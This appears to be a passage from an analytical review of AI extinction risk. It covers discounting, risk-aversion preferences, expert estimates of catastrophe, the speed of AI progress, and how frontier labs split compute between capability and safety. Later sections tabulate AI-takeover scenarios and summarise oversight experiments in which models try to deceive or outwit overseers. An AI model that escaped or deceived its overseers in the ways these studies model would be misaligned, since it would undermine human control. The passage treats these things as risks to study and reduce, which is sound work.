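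Growiec and Prettner argue that people who learn of a greater extinction risk become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. They suggest this paradox as one reason why the world spends so little on prevention, but do not test the explanation against data. They allow an exception when people believe a particular measure would work.

That exception covers many cases, as the earlier example with a flow utility of 6 and a 2 percent discount rate shows. Lowering a permanent hazard by 0.1 percentage points is worth 6.9 units of welfare when the hazard is 1 percent a year but only 0.4 units when it is 10 percent, which is the paradox. But if prevention halves the hazard whatever its size, it is worth 7 units at a hazard of 0.1 percent, 40 at 1 percent and 36 at 10 percent. Recognising a larger danger then makes prevention more valuable, until the danger is very large.

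The paradox also does not arise for a single danger, such as the arrival of AGI in Jones's safety model. In that case, cutting the risk by one percentage point saves 1 percent of the value of the future, whether the risk was initially 5 percent or 50 percent.

### How fast extra consumption loses value

The evidence on γ comes from how people work and save. Chetty (2006) calculated it from 33 studies of how working hours respond to pay, and found an average of about 1. A value above 2 would have required stronger responses than any of the studies had found. By contrast, Hall (1988) found that Americans hardly change the timing of their consumption when interest rates change, which implies a γ of 10 or more. Guvenen (2006) reconciled some of the evidence by giving different people different values of γ, near 1 for wealthy shareholders, who do most of the saving, and near 10 for most other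 people.

Growiec and Prettner use values from 0.7 to 2 and cite all three papers in support, although Hall's estimate is far outside that range. Drupp and colleagues surveyed experts, whose answers had a mean of 1.35 and a median of 1. Utility has an upper limit only when the value is above 1.

If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, the largest one-off risk worth taking for unlimited consumption is 1/[1 + 6(γ − 1)]. This is 32 percent at γ = 1.35, 14.3 percent at γ = 2 (the figure given earlier) and 1.8 percent at γ = 10.

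These estimates all come from ordinary changes in pay, prices and interest rates, but the models use them to value a 55-fold or unlimited rise in consumption, which is far larger than any change in the studies.

### Separating saving from survival

In these models, γ determines both how willing people are to postpone consumption and how much extinction risk the planner will accept for a richer future. Growiec and Prettner object that nobody knows whether the two are linked. Someone may dislike uneven consumption over a lifetime and still accept a high risk of extinction, or the reverse. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders and company heads with an unusually high tolerance for risk may decide whether to deploy powerful AI.

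Economists can separate the two using preferences named after Epstein and Zin, who published their version in 1989. In one common form, welfare from year t onward is

V_t = u(c_t) + β × [E(V_{t+1}^(1−a))]^(1/(1−a)).

Here β is the yearly discount factor, E is the average over possible futures, and a is extra aversion to risk. The function u still contains γ, which controls how people spread consumption over time. When a is zero, this is the ordinary sum of discounted utility.

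Suppose humanity goes extinct next year with probability p, and extinction has a value of zero. The ordinary planner multiplies the value of the future by 1 − p, while this planner multiplies it by (1 − p)^(1/(1−a)). At a = ½ that factor is (1 − p)², so a 10 percent risk counts as a 19 percent risk. Smaller risks also count about double.

At γ = 2, the largest acceptable one-off risk falls from 14.3 to 7.4 percent. In Jones's simple model, the planner with log utility who ran AI for forty years would now treat the 1 percent hazard as 2 percent and never run it. GATE's results would not change, because its main version has no risk. If a were 1 or more, any chance of extinction would make the future worthless.

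However, these figures keep the value of a year of life at 6 years of consumption, which is based on what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. If people feel the same extra aversion to that risk, their payments already reflect it. Recalibrating the model to match the payments brings the limit at γ = 2 back up to 13.4 percent. Separating the two roles of γ therefore matters most if the planner fears extinction more than the same number of separate deaths.

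Bostrom's exponent of 0.74 corresponds to a = 0.26, but it describes choices about a person's own life. Growiec and Prettner call the question "uncharted territory" when it concerns extinction.

### The probability of catastrophe

AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, the largest such survey. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5 percent. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 percent, even though the second event is part of the first and so cannot be more likely. Estimates that double with the phrasing of a question are a weak basis for choosing between, say, a 4 and an 8 percent limit on risk.

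Forecasters with good records give lower figures. In a 2022 tournament, the median "superforecaster" put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. Growiec and Prettner report that forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction from all causes at 5 percent on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. They repeat a warning that these forecasters risk nothing by predicting survival, because no one could collect points after an extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10 percent also includes outcomes in which people survive but AI permanently destroys humanity's potential.

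| Estimate | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Metaculus | March 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent loss of power | 5% or 10% |
| Ord | 2020 | AI causes existential catastrophe within a century | 10% |
| Samotsvety | 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% |
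| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | People lose control of AI in an 18-month takeoff at full speed | 75% |

The last two rows, which Gan uses as the low and high cases, are compatible. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent risk, has a one-in-three chance of happening by 2100, and is the only source of danger, the overall risk is 25 percent.

An overall risk estimate can also hide what the planner most needs to know. Growiec and Prettner offer several sets of made-up probabilities with totals similar to experts' estimates. One can use these to calculate the risk once AI has taken over society's main decisions.

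| Their name for the scenario | Chance of an AI takeover | Chance of catastrophe after a takeover | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 25% | 75% | 19% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 30% | 65% | 20% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 80% | 19% | 15% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 2% | 19% | 0.38% |

Overall risk differs forty-fold between the last two scenarios, but a planner deciding whether to allow a takeover would face the same 19 percent risk in both. The lower overall risk comes from assuming that a takeover is unlikely.

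Jones's spending model also needs an estimate of the risk if nobody spends anything on safety. Forecasts already include the effect of whatever safety work the forecasters expect, so a forecast of 5 percent implies that, in this model, the risk without any safety spending is higher than 5 percent.

### The pace of progress

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

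Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers' models included, the figure is 1.4, perhaps because the earlier data understated Anthropic's progress or because rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

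METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI itself. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

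Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress had already accelerated by about 90 percent in April 2024, close to the start of METR's comparison period. If METR's estimate of a further 1.4-fold speedup across all developers is right, the frontier is now advancing about 2.7 times as fast as in 2022 and 2023.

The planner's deadline depends more on whether the pace of AI progress keeps rising than on whether it has exactly doubled. If AGI was four years away at the old pace, it would arrive in two years at a constant double pace, and in fifteen months if the pace also kept doubling every year. One year of faster progress cannot show that the acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would be less than a year away if it did, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

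People disagree about how much faster research staff must work for overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five times and puts the AI Futures Project's figure at about eight. Anthropic's estimate implies about forty. If progress rises with a power of research speed, these figures correspond to exponents of 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19, all below the 0.5 that Gan assumes for research computing power.

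Forecasts of when AGI will arrive vary just as widely. Growiec and Prettner list a Metaculus median of 2032, as of April 2026, and a median of 2047 from the survey by Grace and colleagues. The survey is the weaker guide because it came before the measured acceleration and three years of progress. Gan cites median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for the takeoff.

Faster progress does not have to raise the risk if safety research speeds up equally. But if only capability work doubles in speed, the earlier ten-year plan reaches AGI in five years, and the risk at arrival rises from 0.2 percent to 2.5 percent.

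### How companies divide their computing power

No company publishes a full account of the split between customers, capability research and safety research. The estimates that Gan collects show how quickly the split can change. About three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research and development in 2024, but only about half in 2025. Anthropic's research and development share was about 60 percent in 2025. Its stock market filing implies that paying customers received at most 38 percent of its compute spending that year, compared with the limit of 27 percent given above for the first half of 2026.

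The only figure for safety covers one week. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6 percent of the company's research compute between July 13 and 20. Even if research used all the compute that did not serve paying customers, safety would have received only 4.4 percent of total compute, slightly less than the 5 percent in Gan's full-speed case.

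In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to the safety of superintelligent AI, and in 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The best plans in the earlier three-way example spent about three to six times as much on safety as on capability, whereas Anthropic's figure suggests about one-fifteenth as much. The example's numbers are illustrative, and safety research may need more people and fewer chips than capability research, but these differences don't easily explain such a wide gap.

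Judging by the same figures, the world appears to spend more on safety than the usual estimate of a little over $100 million a year. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Gan. If the July share was typical, safety work could have used up to about $240 million of that. It is unclear how much of this work reduces the risk of extinction rather than the risk of ordinary misuse or errors.

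The company estimates also leave out most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had less than a quarter of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that even for these companies, it is debatable whether to count the chips that cloud providers use to run the companies' models for other customers.

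To produce better records, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every job their chips run and publish the totals. They think basic logging would be too easy to cheat, but stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be enough to confirm a cut in capability research from 66 to 20 percent of compute, as in their example, but not much help in checking a safety share of only 6 percent.

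### How much risk safety research removes

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan notes that nobody has measured safety productivity in units of risk. Researchers would need to know the chance of catastrophe before and after a piece of safety work, but they cannot observe catastrophes repeatedly. Even a close review gives only a rough judgement of risk. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A rating of "low" does not show how much of the safety came from research and how much from the models' limited abilities.

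Some experiments test whether safety methods keep up with stronger models. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues had AI models play games in which one side tries to deceive or outwit an overseer. They estimated how well a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger model, could control a system 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage wins about ten games out of eleven. The estimated success rate was 52 percent for debates and 10 percent for finding hidden flaws in computer code. Success rates fell further for even stronger systems.

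These results are a reason to doubt the assumption in Gan's main scenario that a fixed set of safety methods will protect equally well against every later model. They do not give a hazard rate, which also depends on how often a system tries to escape oversight and what happens if it succeeds. They also do not show how quickly researchers could find better methods.

For some decisions, the planner does not need to know how productive safety research is. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan has the regulator choose constant compute shares before learning which of 13 possible versions of safety research is true. In the ten versions where safety work does not also advance capability, the chosen split leaves risk within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest an informed regulator could achieve. In the other three, the gap can be as large as 5.9 points, because an informed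 regulator could do much more safety work.

But the risk under the same split depends heavily on how well safety research works. With half of compute going to capability and 14.5 percent to safety, the chance of catastrophe is 31 percent if safety research is one and a half times as productive as Gan assumes, and 77 percent if what researchers learn applies only partly to stronger models. A planner who doesn't know how productive safety research is could therefore still choose how to divide the compute, but couldn't tell whether the project was worth continuing.
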